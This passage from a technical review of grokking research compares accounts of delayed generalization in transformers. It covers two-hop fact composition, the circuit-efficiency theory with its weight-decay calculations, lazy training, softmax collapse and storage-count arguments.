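A more selective version would avoid both problems. Researchers could remove the ID atomic facts that lead to Maria and keep those that lead to Otto. If each entity needs its own anchor, the network should learn Test-OI queries that go through Otto but fail on those that go through Maria.

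Zhang and colleagues found that the transfer can also fail when the ID atomic facts are present. After each pass through the standard data, they trained the upper four layers further on atomic facts by feeding the token vectors directly into layer 5. The network then reached nearly 100% on Test-IO, which standard networks fail, but only about 6% on Test-OI. Few OOD facts became usable as first hops, even though the network had a shared state at r1, had been trained on the ID atomic facts, and had a working second hop.

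They attribute this to interference between the two kinds of atomic training. When they removed the atomic facts from the ordinary training data and trained the lower and upper halves on them separately, Test-OI accuracy rose to 25%. The increase supports their explanation, but 25% is still far below the standard network's result.

The results also fit the idea that the lookup has to happen early. Once the upper layers can find Carl's teacher, training does less to strengthen that lookup in the lower layers, and the model may retrieve Maria too late for the second hop. Training the lower half separately would move the lookup back into the lower layers.

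### Is the success "illusory"?

Ye and colleagues call Test-OI success "illusory" and write that the model "cheats" by reusing representations shaped by ID facts. In their view, training on the atomic fact about Carl's teacher never teaches the model to use that fact as a first hop. The model can answer the query only because the query begins with the same two tokens as the atomic fact, and ID training has already made the kind of state those tokens produce usable. They point out that the success doesn't extend to later hops in two-hop or three-hop queries.

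Zhang and colleagues interpret the same alignment as a sign of real generalization. They call it "concept invariance": the network represents an entity the same way whichever fact leads to it. They consider this a basic requirement for robust multi-hop reasoning.

Their view is more convincing, because success on Test-II also depends on shared representations. The network can answer (Anna, boss, doctor) because its later layers treat Anna's boss and Ben's aunt as the same person, and Ye and colleagues count this as generalization. If reusing a shared representation made success on Test-OI illusory, success on Test-II would be illusory too. The two tests differ in that the network is trained directly on ID facts as first hops, but not on OOD facts.

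Facts seen alone can also become useful in tasks other than composition. *Grokking of Implicit Reasoning in Transformers*, the conference version of Wang and colleagues' paper, reports that networks failed on OOD facts when composing them but succeeded when comparing entities.

Still, this kind of transfer can also produce false answers. Huang and colleagues fine-tuned five large language models on facts about invented people, pairing unrelated facts such as where someone lives and which programming language they use. Only 20% of the people had both facts in the training data, but the models tended to extend the pattern to the rest. For Llama 3 8B, the average rank of the answer that fit the pattern ranged from 0.6 to 1.2 across four invented pairings, where 0 is the top rank. Random guessing among the five candidate answers would average 2.

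In the standard fact dataset, the pattern has no exceptions, so extending it always gives the right answer. High Test-OI accuracy, like high Test-II accuracy, therefore can't show whether the network would detect a case where the pattern fails.

Ye and colleagues also make a narrower, testable claim that the success depends on the overlap between the two inputs. Suppose the second relation came first, as in (doctor, Carl, teacher). The state at "teacher" could then depend on "doctor", so it would no longer have to match the state in the atomic query. If the network learned Test-II but not Test-OI in this format, the overlap would be essential. If it learned both, it would have linked Carl's teacher to Maria without the overlap.

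Another test would add a new atomic fact at the end of Phase III, for example that Dora's tutor is Maria. If the network could name the doctor of Dora's tutor as soon as it had learned this fact, it would have acquired a general way to make new facts usable. If it needed another long period of training, the result would be closer to Ye and colleagues' description, in which each OOD fact slowly joins a cluster that other facts have formed.

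### Is one code cheaper than two?

Weight decay could explain why the state at "teacher" keeps changing after the network has learned the atomic fact. According to the efficiency theory of grokking, weight decay favours circuits that produce large logits from small weights. If the network has two codes for Maria, it may need separate weights to turn each one into her name. With a single code, it could use one set of weights.

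Huang and colleagues' model shows how this could work. Weight decay penalizes the sum of the squared weights. For a table stored as the product of two matrices, half the smallest possible sum equals the table's nuclear norm. In the example of Alice and Raul, this norm falls from about 2.24 when z = 0 to 2 when z = 1, so weight decay favors giving both people the same row. This depends on how the network stores its facts, however. If it stores each entry directly, weight decay favors leaving Raul's language blank, because the Frobenius norm is then about 1.73 instead of 2.

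The closest experiment on transformers is Lin and colleagues' work with identity examples. When the task had many first relations, stronger weight decay substantially improved accuracy on unseen two-hop queries. The states for queries such as (Anna, boss) also moved closer to those for the input token "Maria", which did not happen with standard settings.

This is evidence that regularization can promote alignment, but not that it does so by penalizing a shared code less than separate ones. Smaller starting weights had about the same effect as stronger weight decay. The comparison of states also relies on a two-dimensional plot of six examples per setting, made with a method that can distort distances. The networks were not trained on two-hop queries, so they had no second phase that a third could follow.

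The runs with fewer ID facts are also hard to explain by efficiency alone. Merging two codes for Maria would remove one code whether four or ten OOD facts lead to her, yet the third phase appeared at 80/20 and not at 50/50. Efficiency might still determine which solution the network would eventually reach, and the number of OOD facts might determine how long it takes.

Ye et al. and Zhang et al. both used a weight decay of 0.1 in their standard runs, so their results can't show how much weight decay contributes to the third phase. Researchers could test its effect by saving a network at the end of Phase II and continuing training from that point with several weight decay values. If the alignment happens because a shared code needs smaller weights, Test-OI accuracy should rise sooner with somewhat stronger weight decay, and much later or not at all with none.

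## What makes one circuit more efficient than another?

Weight decay could explain why a network replaces a stored answer with a two-step computation even after it answers (Anna, boss, landlord) correctly and its training error is almost zero. Varma, Shah and colleagues (2023), in *Explaining grokking through circuit efficiency*, argue that weight decay favors the circuit that gives the same training answers with smaller weights. They developed and tested this theory on modular arithmetic, not on facts. In addition modulo 113, for example, 100 + 50 gives 37, the remainder after dividing 150 by 113.

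### Two pressures on the weights

The theory starts from a loss with two terms:

L(θ) = L_CE(θ) + (λ/2)‖θ‖²

Here θ is the list of all the network's weights, ‖θ‖ is the parameter norm (the square root of the sum of the squared weights), and λ is the strength of weight decay. The cross-entropy L_CE is the average of −log p over the training examples, where p is the probability the network gives to the right answer.

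A network can keep lowering its cross-entropy long after all its training answers are right. If the correct logit is 10 higher than each of the other 112, the cross-entropy is about 0.005. Doubling every logit would leave the answer unchanged but reduce the cross-entropy to about 0.0000002. But larger logits usually need larger weights, which increase the second term. Training settles where raising the logits further would increase the second term by as much as it lowers the cross-entropy.

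A more efficient circuit gets larger logits from the same parameter norm. To compare two circuits, Varma and colleagues scale them until they produce the same average logit, then compare their norms. The circuit with the lower norm, P, is more efficient. (Their networks used AdamW, which shrinks the weights directly instead of adding a term to the loss, so the formula describes those runs only approximately.)

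### Three ingredients and a small simulation

According to the theory, a network will grok if three conditions hold:

1. **Two circuits.** The network can fit its training data with either a memorizing or a generalizing circuit.
2. **Efficiency.** The generalizing circuit is more efficient.
3. **Speed.** The generalizing circuit takes longer to learn.

The network first fits its training data with the memorizing circuit, because that circuit develops faster. As the generalizing circuit develops, relying on it more lets the network produce the same logits with smaller weights. The memorizing circuit then shrinks, and test accuracy rises.

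Varma and colleagues checked that these conditions are sufficient by building a simulation with nothing else in it. Each circuit is a fixed lookup table. Both tables give the right answers to the training questions. On test questions, the generalizing table is right and the memorizing table is confidently wrong. Training changes only how strongly each table contributes to the logits:

logits = w_G × (generalizing table) + w_M × (memorizing table)

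To control how quickly each circuit learned, they made each weight a product of two numbers, such as w_G = a × b, with a starting at 0. The gradient for a is proportional to b, and the product multiplies a by b again, so at first the weight grows in proportion to b². They started b at 0.005 for the generalizing circuit and 1 for the memorizing one, so the generalizing weight initially grows 40,000 times more slowly. They also gave the memorizing circuit twice the parameter norm of the generalizing circuit.

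With all three ingredients, the simulation produced the usual grokking curves. The generalizing circuit began to grow noticeably by about step 2,500 and then replaced most of the memorizing one, while the total norm fell. When the researchers made the generalizing circuit less efficient than the memorizing one, test loss never fell. When they let both circuits learn equally fast, test loss fell alongside training loss, without a delay.

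The simulation shows that the conditions can produce grokking, but not that real networks meet them. The researchers chose the difference in learning speed themselves. The theory doesn't explain why a generalizing circuit should take longer to learn, which the researchers list as an open question.

### How weight decay divides the work

Weight decay could remove the memorizing circuit completely or only weaken it. To see which, we can assume both circuits give identical logits on the training data, so the cross-entropy depends only on their total weight, w_G + w_M. With this total fixed at 10, we only need to find the split with the lowest weight-decay penalty.

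This cost depends on how a circuit's norm grows as its output grows. In a simple network with κ layers, multiplying every parameter by c multiplies the output by c^κ. Multiplying the output by w therefore means multiplying the parameters by w^(1/κ). The circuit's norm is then w^(1/κ)P, and the total squared norm is

cost = P_G² w_G^(2/κ) + P_M² w_M^(2/κ).

If κ = 1 and the memorizing circuit's squared norm is four times the generalizing circuit's (P_G² = 1 and P_M² = 4), the penalty is w_G² + 4w_M².

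| w_G | w_M | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 400 |
| 5 | 5 | 125 |
| 8 | 2 | 80 |
| 10 | 0 | 100 |

The best split is 80% generalizing and 20% memorizing, which has a lower total penalty than relying on the generalizing circuit alone. Each circuit's penalty grows with the square of its weight, so the first units of weight in either circuit add very little. Moving weight to the memorizing circuit therefore lowers the total until one more unit would add the same penalty in either circuit, which here means 2w_G = 8w_M, or w_G = 4w_M.

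With κ = 2, the penalty is w_G + 4w_M. Moving a unit from memorizing to generalizing lowers it by 3, however many units have already moved, so the penalty is lowest when every unit is in the generalizing circuit.

For any κ below 2, setting the two marginal costs equal gives

w_G / w_M = (P_M / P_G)^(2κ/(2−κ)).

This agrees with Theorem D.4 in the paper, which covers ordinary weight decay. In the theorem, each circuit's weight is proportional to P^(−2κ/(2−κ)) if κ is below 2, and only the most efficient circuit keeps any weight if κ is 2 or more. With κ = 1 and a norm ratio of 2, the formula gives a weight ratio of 2² = 4, which is the 80/20 split in the table. The simulation used κ = 1.2 with the same norm ratio, which gives a split of 8 to 1, or about 89/11.

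When the generalizing circuit is the less efficient one in the simulation, Varma and colleagues' theorem implies that the best split would still give it about a ninth of the weight. They write that the circuit "never grows" in this case, but a longer run might show some growth, though too little to correct the test answers.

The theorem gives the optimal split, but training may not reach it. With κ = 4, for example, the quantity to minimize is √w_G + 4√w_M. Suppose a network has all 10 units of its weight in the memorizing circuit and moves 0.01 units to the generalizing circuit. The first term rises by 0.1 and the second falls by only about 0.006, so the total increases, even though moving all 10 units would reduce it from 12.6 to 3.2. In this case, small steps would not lead the network away from memorization, so its final split can depend on its initial one.

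### Why memorizing gets more expensive

The argument so far depends on the generalizing circuit being more efficient. Varma and colleagues derive this from the size of the training set. A circuit that adds its two inputs will answer a new training example correctly without any change, while a memorizing circuit has to store one more answer, which requires larger weights to produce the same logit. With enough examples, memorizing should therefore become the less efficient method.

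With very few examples, the memorizing circuit should be more efficient. At some larger, critical dataset size, the two circuits are equally efficient. The theory predicts grokking well above this size and lasting memorization well below it.

Suppose that, to produce the same logits, the generalizing circuit needs a squared norm of 50 and the memorizing circuit needs 0.05 per training example. These numbers are invented, and the memorizing circuit's squared norm may not grow linearly with the number of examples.

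| Training examples | Squared norm, memorizing | Squared norm, generalizing | Generalizing share if κ = 1 | Generalizing share if κ = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 250 | 12.5 | 50 | 20% | 0% |
| 1,000 | 50 | 50 | 50% | Any |
| 4,000 | 200 | 50 | 80% | 100% |

The critical size here is 1,000. As the dataset grows, the network shifts from one circuit to the other gradually when κ = 1 and abruptly when κ = 2.

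The table omits the strength of weight decay because it multiplies the penalty on both circuits equally, so it cancels when we compare them. Stronger weight decay can shrink the total weight and change how long the shift takes, but it should not change the critical size.

### Tests on addition modulo 113

Varma and colleagues tested these predictions by training one-layer transformers on different fractions of the full addition table for modulus 113, which has 12,769 entries.

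They first measured how efficiency depends on dataset size, using networks that contained only one of the two circuits. To get networks that only memorized, they trained on random answers, which no general method can produce. For networks that only generalized, they trained on large datasets and kept those in which over 95% of the logits' norm matched a known trigonometric method for modular addition. To produce a given logit, the memorizing networks needed a larger parameter norm for larger datasets, while the generalizing networks needed about the same norm at every size.

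Both results match the theory, but the random seed made a large difference, and some memorizing networks were more efficient than the generalizing ones. Using random answers may also make memorizing look less efficient than it would be on real addition. There, a + b and b + a have the same answer, so a memorizing circuit could store each pair once, which it can't do when the two answers are random and unrelated. This would shift the critical dataset size, but it wouldn't change the conclusion that memorizing becomes less efficient as the dataset grows.

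In the second test, the researchers trained a network on the whole table until it answered everything correctly, then continued training it on only part of the table. When that part was small enough, the network underwent what they call ungrokking, in which accuracy on the other sums fell to nearly zero while training accuracy stayed perfect.

The researchers only removed examples, whereas neural networks often forget old tasks when they learn new ones. Removing examples could be enough to cause forgetting because memorizing becomes the more efficient method when few answers are left to store. As the theory predicts, accuracy fell from high to low within a narrow range of dataset sizes, and the curves for different strengths of weight decay almost coincided. In nine further tasks, involving modular arithmetic and permutations, accuracy also fell in many cases, and the strength of weight decay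 made little difference in most of them.

The third test looked for networks that generalized only partly, which the researchers call semi-grokking. This might happen if the two circuits are about equally efficient and a network keeps both. They trained 200 networks, 10 for each of 20 dataset sizes between 1,500 and 2,050. At least 6 clearly ended with middling test accuracy long after they had fitted their training data, including one that reached 83%.

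This is weaker evidence for the theory than ungrokking. The theory allows either a mixture of circuits or a single one near the critical size, so it would also have fit the results if no network had stopped halfway. Some plateaus were temporary. One network stayed near 55% for about 10 million epochs, then rose to 100% as its parameter norm suddenly dropped. The researchers suspect that many of the six networks would also have generalized fully with more training.

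If κ is the number of layers, lasting mixtures are also unexpected. Even a one-layer transformer multiplies its input by several weight matrices in turn, which suggests that κ is above 2 and that only one circuit should last. Mixtures may appear anyway because the real circuits share weights or because the networks have not finished training. Either way, the allocation formula is better for explaining why mixtures are possible than for predicting them in a particular network.

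The tests also show that the critical size depends on the network's starting point as well as the task. Networks that had already learned to generalize reached about 70% test accuracy with 800 to 1,000 examples, but a network trained from scratch needed about 2,000. Varma and colleagues conclude that the critical size is "an oversimplified concept". In a related comparison, networks that started out generalizing also ended with lower training loss than networks that started from random weights, so training from scratch had not reached the lowest-loss solution available.

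### Grokking without weight decay

The main objection to the theory is that some networks grok without weight decay. In *Grokking as the Transition from Lazy to Rich Training Dynamics* (Kumar, Bordelon and colleagues, 2023), a two-layer network learned addition modulo 23 by plain gradient descent with no weight decay. It still generalized late, and its parameter norm rose during training. *When Data Falls Short* (2025) reports similar results for modular arithmetic and concludes that grokking doesn't require a falling norm.

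Varma and colleagues had acknowledged this problem in their paper, where they argued that their explanation was incomplete but not wrong. Something else in training, such as a built-in tendency of gradient descent, may also favor the generalizing circuit. The speed of the transition would then depend on both this tendency and weight decay, which would explain why grokking usually takes longer with weaker weight decay but doesn't always disappear without it.

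*The Norm-Separation Delay Law of Grokking* (2026) varies weight decay on arithmetic modulo 97, with 10 seeds per setting. The results are consistent with the first part of this reply.

| Weight decay | Runs that grokked | Average steps to grok |
|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 0 of 10 | – |
| 0.01 | 0 of 10 | – |
| 0.1 | 10 of 10 | 12,700 |
| 0.3 | 10 of 10 | 4,900 |
| 0.5 | 10 of 10 | 3,150 |
| 1.0 | 10 of 10 | 2,100 |
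| 2.0 | 3 of 10 | 43,667 |
| 5.0 | 0 of 10 | – |

Raising weight decay from 0.1 to 1.0 made grokking about six times faster. If the time is roughly inversely proportional to weight decay, a setting of 0.01 would need well over 100,000 steps, so the failures at the top of the table may only mean that training ended too soon. Very strong weight decay can prevent a network from fitting its data properly. Within a moderate range, the strength of weight decay may not affect which solution the network finally reaches.

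A rising norm is also weaker evidence against the theory than it appears, because efficiency concerns the norm needed to produce a given logit, not the total norm. Without weight decay, training on cross-entropy keeps increasing the logits, so a network could become more efficient while its weights grow. *When Data Falls Short* compares the final norm with the norm at the start of training, but a better test would compare memorizing and generalizing solutions at equal logits.

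This defense works less well for the network that Kumar and colleagues trained with squared error, which sets a target value for each output instead of rewarding ever larger outputs. If the norm rises while the training outputs stay near their targets, a preference for small norms can't easily explain the change.

In runs with a delay, the norm usually falls. *Quantifying the Memorization-to-Generalization Transition* (2026) tracked 14 such runs on two tasks, and in every one the norm was lower when the network generalized than when it had finished memorizing, with a median ratio of 0.42. Runs in which the norm fell faster also grokked sooner. But weight decay could both shrink the norm and cause generalization in some other way, so this correlation doesn't show that the falling norm causes generalization.

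### Large starting weights and slow features

Other explanations focus on the third ingredient, the slow arrival of the generalizing circuit. Kumar and colleagues attribute it to lazy training, in which a network fits its data while its weights barely move. For small changes from the starting weights θ₀, the output is approximately

f(θ, x) ≈ f(θ₀, x) + ∇f(θ₀, x) · (θ − θ₀).

Under this approximation, the network can only reweight the features it has at the start. It may fit the training data and still generalize badly. Generalization comes later, when the weights have moved far enough to change the features. This stage is called rich training.

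We can make a network lazier by multiplying its output by a large constant, because much smaller weight changes then have the same effect on the output. Kumar and colleagues found that a larger constant lengthened the delay and a smaller one removed it. They got the same result in a one-layer transformer trained on modular addition with cross-entropy and AdamW, a setting much like that of Varma and colleagues. Since they changed the scale directly, this is good evidence that laziness affects the delay.

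The efficiency theory assumes that generalizing circuits are slow to learn but doesn't explain why. Lazy training could be the reason, so the two accounts are compatible. Kumar and colleagues also suggest that weight decay may help a network leave the lazy stage by forcing its features to change.

*Dichotomy of Early and Late Phase Implicit Biases Can Provably Induce Grokking* (Lyu, Jin and colleagues, 2023) connects the two ideas with a proof about networks that start with weights multiplied by a large factor α and train with a small but non-zero weight decay λ. An implicit bias is a training method's tendency to find certain solutions among all those that fit the data. In these networks, the large weights first create a bias toward a lazy solution, and weight decay later creates a bias toward a solution with a small norm.

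The time of the change follows from how fast the starting weights shrink. During the early stage, the weights are approximately α e^(−λt) times their original unscaled values. The large factor has worn off when α e^(−λt) = 1, which gives

t = (1/λ) log α.

Halving the weight decay therefore doubles the delay. The researchers prove that, for large α, the network is still at the lazy solution slightly before this time and has left it slightly after, so the change is sharp.

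In their experiments on addition modulo 97, larger starting weights or weaker weight decay also delayed the rise in test accuracy. Without weight decay, the network still generalized perfectly in the end, but its test accuracy rose gradually rather than suddenly.

Lyu and colleagues also built a task on which the second stage lowers test accuracy. The network first reached 100% accuracy on both training and test data. With further training on the same data, its test accuracy fell to nearly 50%, which is chance for two classes. They call this drop misgrokking. A small norm helps only if the low-norm solution suits the task, so the efficiency theory needs a separate argument that the generalizing solution has the lower norm.

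### When the logits grow too large

Computers store numbers with limited precision, and Prieto, Barsbey and colleagues (2025), in *Grokking at the Edge of Numerical Stability*, show that this can stop a network from grokking. Softmax adds up the exponentials of all the logits to calculate the probability of the right answer. Suppose the correct logit is 25 higher than each of the other 112. The other exponentials then add up to less than two billionths of the correct one. In ordinary 32-bit arithmetic, adding such a small fraction to 1 gives exactly 1, so the computer calculates a probability of exactly 1 and a loss of exactly 0.

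The gradient for the correct answer then vanishes too. Prieto and colleagues call this softmax collapse. In networks trained on addition modulo 113 without weight decay, test accuracy stopped improving when this collapse began. With 64-bit numbers, the collapse began later and test accuracy rose further. When the researchers replaced softmax with a function that grows more slowly, the networks grokked without weight decay, and their norms increased substantially.

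Softmax collapse explains why grokking can fail without weight decay, but not why it is late when it does occur. Prieto and colleagues attribute the delay to a change in the updates just before the collapse. Once the model gets the training answers right, the easiest way to reduce the loss is to scale up all the weights, which raises the logits without changing any answers. This scaling comes to dominate the updates.

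They tested this with an optimizer called ⊥Grad, which removes the part of each gradient that points along the current weights:

g_⊥ = g − (g·θ / θ·θ) θ

The network can then no longer reduce its loss just by scaling itself up. It generalized without weight decay and with no initial overfitting, and one version reached 100% test accuracy within 400 steps. Prieto and colleagues therefore think weight decay causes grokking mainly by limiting this scaling and the resulting numerical errors.

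Their experiment shows that these networks can generalize without weight decay, but it is compatible with a broader form of the efficiency theory. A small step at right angles to the weights leaves their norm almost unchanged. To reduce its cross-entropy at a nearly fixed norm, a network has to produce larger differences between logits from the same weight norm, which is close to what Varma and colleagues mean by efficiency.

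The same reasoning could explain the extra tendency that Varma and colleagues' explanation requires in networks without weight decay. Prieto and colleagues cite earlier proofs that, in certain networks, gradient descent keeps increasing the margin (the gap between the correct logit and the highest incorrect one) relative to the size of the weights, even after training accuracy reaches 100%. With limited numerical precision, softmax collapse can stop this increase early.

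The two accounts differ more clearly on ungrokking. A preference for efficient circuits explains why a network that already generalizes would start memorizing when its dataset is reduced. Preventing logit growth does not obviously explain this, because the network already fits every remaining example. Researchers could test the two accounts by taking a network that has grokked, reducing its training set to a few hundred sums, and continuing training with ⊥Grad and no weight decay. If the network returned to memorizing, a preference for efficient circuits would be the better explanation. If it kept generalizing, weight decay itself would probably be necessary for ungrokking.

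### Is any of these causes necessary?

Nobody appears to have tested all these explanations against each other on the same networks. Several recent papers instead prove that grokking occurs in models simple enough to solve mathematically, so any proposed cause absent from those models is not necessary for grokking.

Xu, Vardi and Safran (2026), in *To Grok Grokking*, prove that grokking occurs in ridge regression, which is linear regression with weight decay. A linear model can't change its features, so grokking doesn't always require a change from lazy to rich training. They also show that changing the training settings can lengthen or remove the delay before the model generalizes.

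*Statistical Vignettes on the Grokking Phenomenon* (Gning and Dohmatob, 2026) analyzes a model that groks without weight decay. Each example has one weak but perfectly reliable feature, of size ε, and many random features unrelated to the label. The model quickly fits most training labels using chance patterns in the random features. It learns the reliable feature more slowly because a weak feature produces small gradients.

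Weight decay works against generalization in this model. To make use of a weak feature, the model needs large weights, and weight decay penalizes them. If full use of the reliable feature corresponds to a value of 1, training ends at

max(0, 1 − λ/(εq)),

where q is the fraction of the label pattern that the random features can't explain. One of their experiments had 400 examples, 360 random features and ε = 0.01, so q was about 0.1. With no weight decay, the final value is 1. With λ = 0.0001 it is 0.9, and with λ = 0.001 it is 0, so the model never generalizes.

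Delayed generalization therefore doesn't require the generalizing solution to be more efficient. But this model differs from the situation Varma and colleagues describe, because its random features can't fit the training data perfectly by themselves. The model has to learn the reliable feature to reduce its training loss further, whereas a network with a perfect memorizing circuit can fit the training data without a generalizing one.

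*A Spectral Theory of Grokking* (2026) returns weight decay to a central role, as the cause of the change in features. The paper derives this for a class of networks trained with squared error. Weight decay prevents these networks from fitting their training data exactly, and the small remaining error keeps changing their features after memorization. The theory predicts that the time to generalize is inversely proportional to the product of the learning rate and the weight decay, and a large grid of networks trained on modular addition followed this rule.

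*Grokking on the Weight-Decay Clock* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion about timing, starting instead from changes to the weights that leave every training answer the same. The training data can't correct errors in those directions, so only weight decay acts on them. In modular addition, the measured delay again followed the predicted scaling.

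## Does efficiency explain the shift away from memorized answers?

In 2024, Wang and colleagues applied the efficiency theory to fact composition. They counted how many items each circuit has to store and argued that weight decay favors the generalizing circuit because that circuit stores fewer items. Their count fits several of their results, but it only estimates each circuit's efficiency, and other explanations fit the same results.

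### Counting what each circuit stores

The memorizing circuit stores every atomic fact, because the network has to answer one-hop queries too. It also stores a separate answer for every two-hop training query. In the small graph, it would store (Anna, boss, landlord) → Emma in addition to the facts about Anna's boss and Maria's landlord.

The generalizing circuit stores no two-hop answers, but it stores many facts twice. The lower layers store all the atomic facts and retrieve the first hop, for example, that Anna's boss is Maria. The computation can't return to those layers to look up Maria's landlord, so the upper layers need their own copy of that fact. They need copies only of facts used as second hops in training.

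The standard graph has 40,000 atomic facts, of which 38,000 are ID facts. For an inferred-to-atomic ratio φ, the circuits store

memorizing: 40,000 + 38,000φ items

generalizing: at most 40,000 + 38,000 = 78,000 items.

| Ratio | Two-hop training queries | Items, memorizing | Items, generalizing | Memorizing ÷ generalizing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 38,000 | 78,000 | 78,000 at most | 1.0 |
| 3.6 | 136,800 | 176,800 | 78,000 at most | 2.3 |
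| 7.2 (standard) | 273,600 | 313,600 | 78,000 at most | 4.0 |
| 18 | 684,000 | 724,000 | 78,000 at most | 9.3 |

The two circuits appear to need equal storage at a ratio of 1. Above that, each extra training query adds an item to the memorizing circuit and almost nothing to the generalizing one. Both circuits need other parts, such as the attention that carries the bridge from r1 to r2, but Wang and colleagues ignore these because their relative size becomes negligible as the number of facts grows.

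However, 78,000 is an upper limit, and the generalizing circuit needs fewer items when the ratio is low. At a ratio of 1, each ID fact serves as a second hop once on average, but by chance about 37% should never serve as one. The upper layers would then need only about 24,000 copies, for a total of 64,000 items.

The generalizing circuit never needs to store more items than the memorizing one, because at least one training query uses each copy in the upper layers. If all items took the same capacity to store, efficiency would not favor memorization at any ratio. A break-even ratio above zero exists only if a copied fact takes more capacity to store than a memorized answer.

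The count is also consistent with the failure on OOD second hops, because copying the 2,000 OOD facts into the upper layers would raise the total to 80,000 items without improving any training answer.

### Ratio or dataset size?

Raising the ratio on a graph of fixed size makes Test-II accuracy rise sooner, but it also enlarges the training set. To separate the effect of the ratio from that of training set size, Wang and colleagues added entities while keeping the ratio fixed. The delay, measured in passes through the data, hardly changed.

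The number of items each circuit has to store may explain this. With 4,000 entities, the graph has 80,000 atomic facts, and a ratio of 7.2 gives 547,200 training queries. The memorizing circuit then stores 627,200 items and the generalizing circuit at most 156,000. Both totals are double those for 2,000 entities, so memorizing still takes about four times as many items.

Wang and colleagues conclude that grokking depends on the distribution of the training data, not its size, and they present this as a correction to the idea of a critical dataset size. The two views conflict less than they seem to, because the idea of a critical size assumes that the generalizing circuit is equally efficient however many examples there are. That is reasonable for addition but not for a growing set of random facts. On a graph of fixed size, adding training queries does speed up generalization.

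However, counting items doesn't explain why the delay stays constant in passes through the data. With a fixed batch size, doubling the dataset doubles the steps in each pass, so the delay lasted about twice as many steps on the larger dataset. Weight decay acts at every step, so if the delay depended only on how long weight decay had been shrinking the memorizing circuit, it should have stayed constant in steps and halved in passes.

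The ratio also changes how much evidence the network has that two facts lead to the same entity. Two ID facts that lead to Maria share φ²/19 two-hop training answers on average, which is 0.7 at a ratio of 3.6, 2.7 at 7.2 and 17 at 18. This number doesn't depend on how many entities the graph has. So even without appealing to efficiency, we would expect from Chang and colleagues' work on functional equivalence that the ratio affects the speed of generalization and the size of the graph does not.

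A smaller experiment by Zhang and Chen shows how hard it is to separate the two explanations. They raised the number of two-hop training sentences from two to four per fact in the source graph. When trained on answers alone, an ordinary 8-layer transformer went from 10% to 74% accuracy on unseen in-distribution questions. But it also trained for about 50% more steps, because each pass over the data was longer.

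| Two-hop sentences per fact | Items, memorizing | Items, generalizing | Shared answers per pair of facts | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 20,000 | 15,000 at most | 0.4 | 10% |
| 4 | 30,000 | 15,000 at most | 1.6 | 74% |

The number of items the memorizing circuit must store, relative to the generalizing circuit, rose by half while the number of shared answers quadrupled, so either change could explain the improvement. The first row shows that a network can still fail on most unseen questions after 120,000 steps, even when the generalizing circuit has fewer items to store. The count may indicate which circuit is more efficient, but it doesn't predict how long the network will take to start using that circuit.

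### Do networks really store facts twice?

The count assumes that a generalizing network keeps a second copy of its facts in the upper layers. The failure on Test-IO queries supports this assumption, because the network identifies Maria but can't retrieve a fact about her that appeared only on its own in training.

Venuto and Venuto provide further support. When they repeated only some of the OOD facts in their placeholder format, which puts the relation where r2 normally appears, the network composed only some of the OOD queries. We would expect this if the upper layers acquire facts one at a time.

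In another test, which is harder to explain by counting, they showed the network all the OOD facts in the new format but none of the ID facts, and composition with OOD facts failed. The network could apparently answer the extra examples without making those facts available to the second hop. They suggest that the ID facts connect the new format to the computation the network uses for two-hop queries.

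Counting copies doesn't predict that connection. When both kinds of fact appear in the new format, a network could answer all the extra examples from its lower-layer copy, without copying the OOD facts. Instead, the network made the OOD facts available for the second hop too. Where a network stores its facts therefore seems to depend on more than the number of copies.

*Examining Two Hop Reasoning Through Information Content Scaling* (Johnston, Sanz and Belrose, 2025) comes closest to testing the count directly. To find out how many bits of information a network stores when it learns to answer two-hop questions, the researchers trained small transformers, with 250,000 to 15 million parameters, on questions about up to 250,000 invented people. Each person had 17 relations to other people and 4 properties, such as a birth city.

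They started from an earlier finding by Zeyuan Allen-Zhu and Yuanzhi Li that well-trained transformers can store about 2 bits of factual information per parameter. They then considered three ways in which a network might answer two-hop questions. For a dataset of 1,000 people, these would require different numbers of stored answers:

| Method | Stored answers | Calculation |
|---|---|---|
| Store each fact once and reuse it for both hops | 21,000 | 1,000 × 21 |
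| Store each fact twice, once for each hop | 42,000 | 1,000 × 21 × 2 |
| Memorize every two-hop answer | 357,000 | 1,000 × 17 × 21 |

For each method, they converted the stored answers into bits and used the network's remaining error to estimate how much of that information it had learned. The estimates came closest to 2 bits per parameter when they assumed that the network stores each fact twice. When networks wrote out the intermediate person before answering, the results instead fit storing each fact once.

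The networks' mistakes were consistent with this. The networks answered unseen questions correctly if both facts had appeared in the right positions in other two-hop questions, and failed if one had not.

This is good evidence for a second copy. But Johnston and colleagues measured only about 1.6 bits per parameter in their own one-hop networks, so the benchmark is uncertain, and their results for deeper networks were less consistent. They also measured stored information rather than parameter norm, and a network could store the same number of bits with large or small weights.

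Their small networks were close to the limit of what they could store, but the standard fact-composition network is not. Its eight layers contain roughly 57 million weights, enough to store over 100 million bits at 2 bits per weight. Memorizing 313,600 answers would take about 3.4 million bits, at 11 bits for each choice among 2,000 entities. The standard network has room for every memorized answer, so if it loses them, lack of space is not the reason.

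### A cheaper solution that networks failed to find

Johnston and colleagues also found that some networks kept memorizing even when composing facts would have taken less storage. They reduced the number of relations from 17 to 4 and kept the 4 properties, so storing each fact twice would take 16 answers per person, while memorizing every two-hop answer would take 32. Some very small networks still memorized the two-hop answers, hardly learned the one-hop facts, and never answered unseen questions correctly.

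The researchers trace this to how often the network saw each question. Both datasets had 10 two-hop questions for every one-hop question. With 4 relations, there are 4 times as many different two-hop questions as one-hop questions, so the network saw each two-hop question 2.5 times as often as each one-hop question. With 17 relations, it saw each two-hop question only about 0.6 times as often.

They think the networks filled their limited capacity with two-hop answers first. Learning the one-hop facts, which the networks needed for composition, would have meant losing some of those answers and raising the error for a while. Gradient descent tends to avoid such temporary increases.

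The standard network has more capacity and is trained on each atomic fact as often as each two-hop query, so it probably doesn't get stuck in this way. But the result shows that a more efficient circuit won't always replace a less efficient one. There also has to be a path from one to the other along which the loss keeps falling during training.

### What changes inside the network during the delay?

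Wang and colleagues used a version of causal tracing on 300 training queries to follow the change during the delay. For a query like (Anna, boss, landlord), they would replace "boss" with a random relation that changes the network's answer, then insert the resulting layer-5 state at r1 into the normal run.

The causal strength of the state is the share of queries whose answer changes when the state is inserted. If the answers to 240 of the 300 queries changed, its strength would be 0.8.

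This strength was very low when training accuracy levelled off, then grew during the delay, although the bridge was readable from the state throughout. The network had answered these queries correctly all along, so it must have changed how it answered them.

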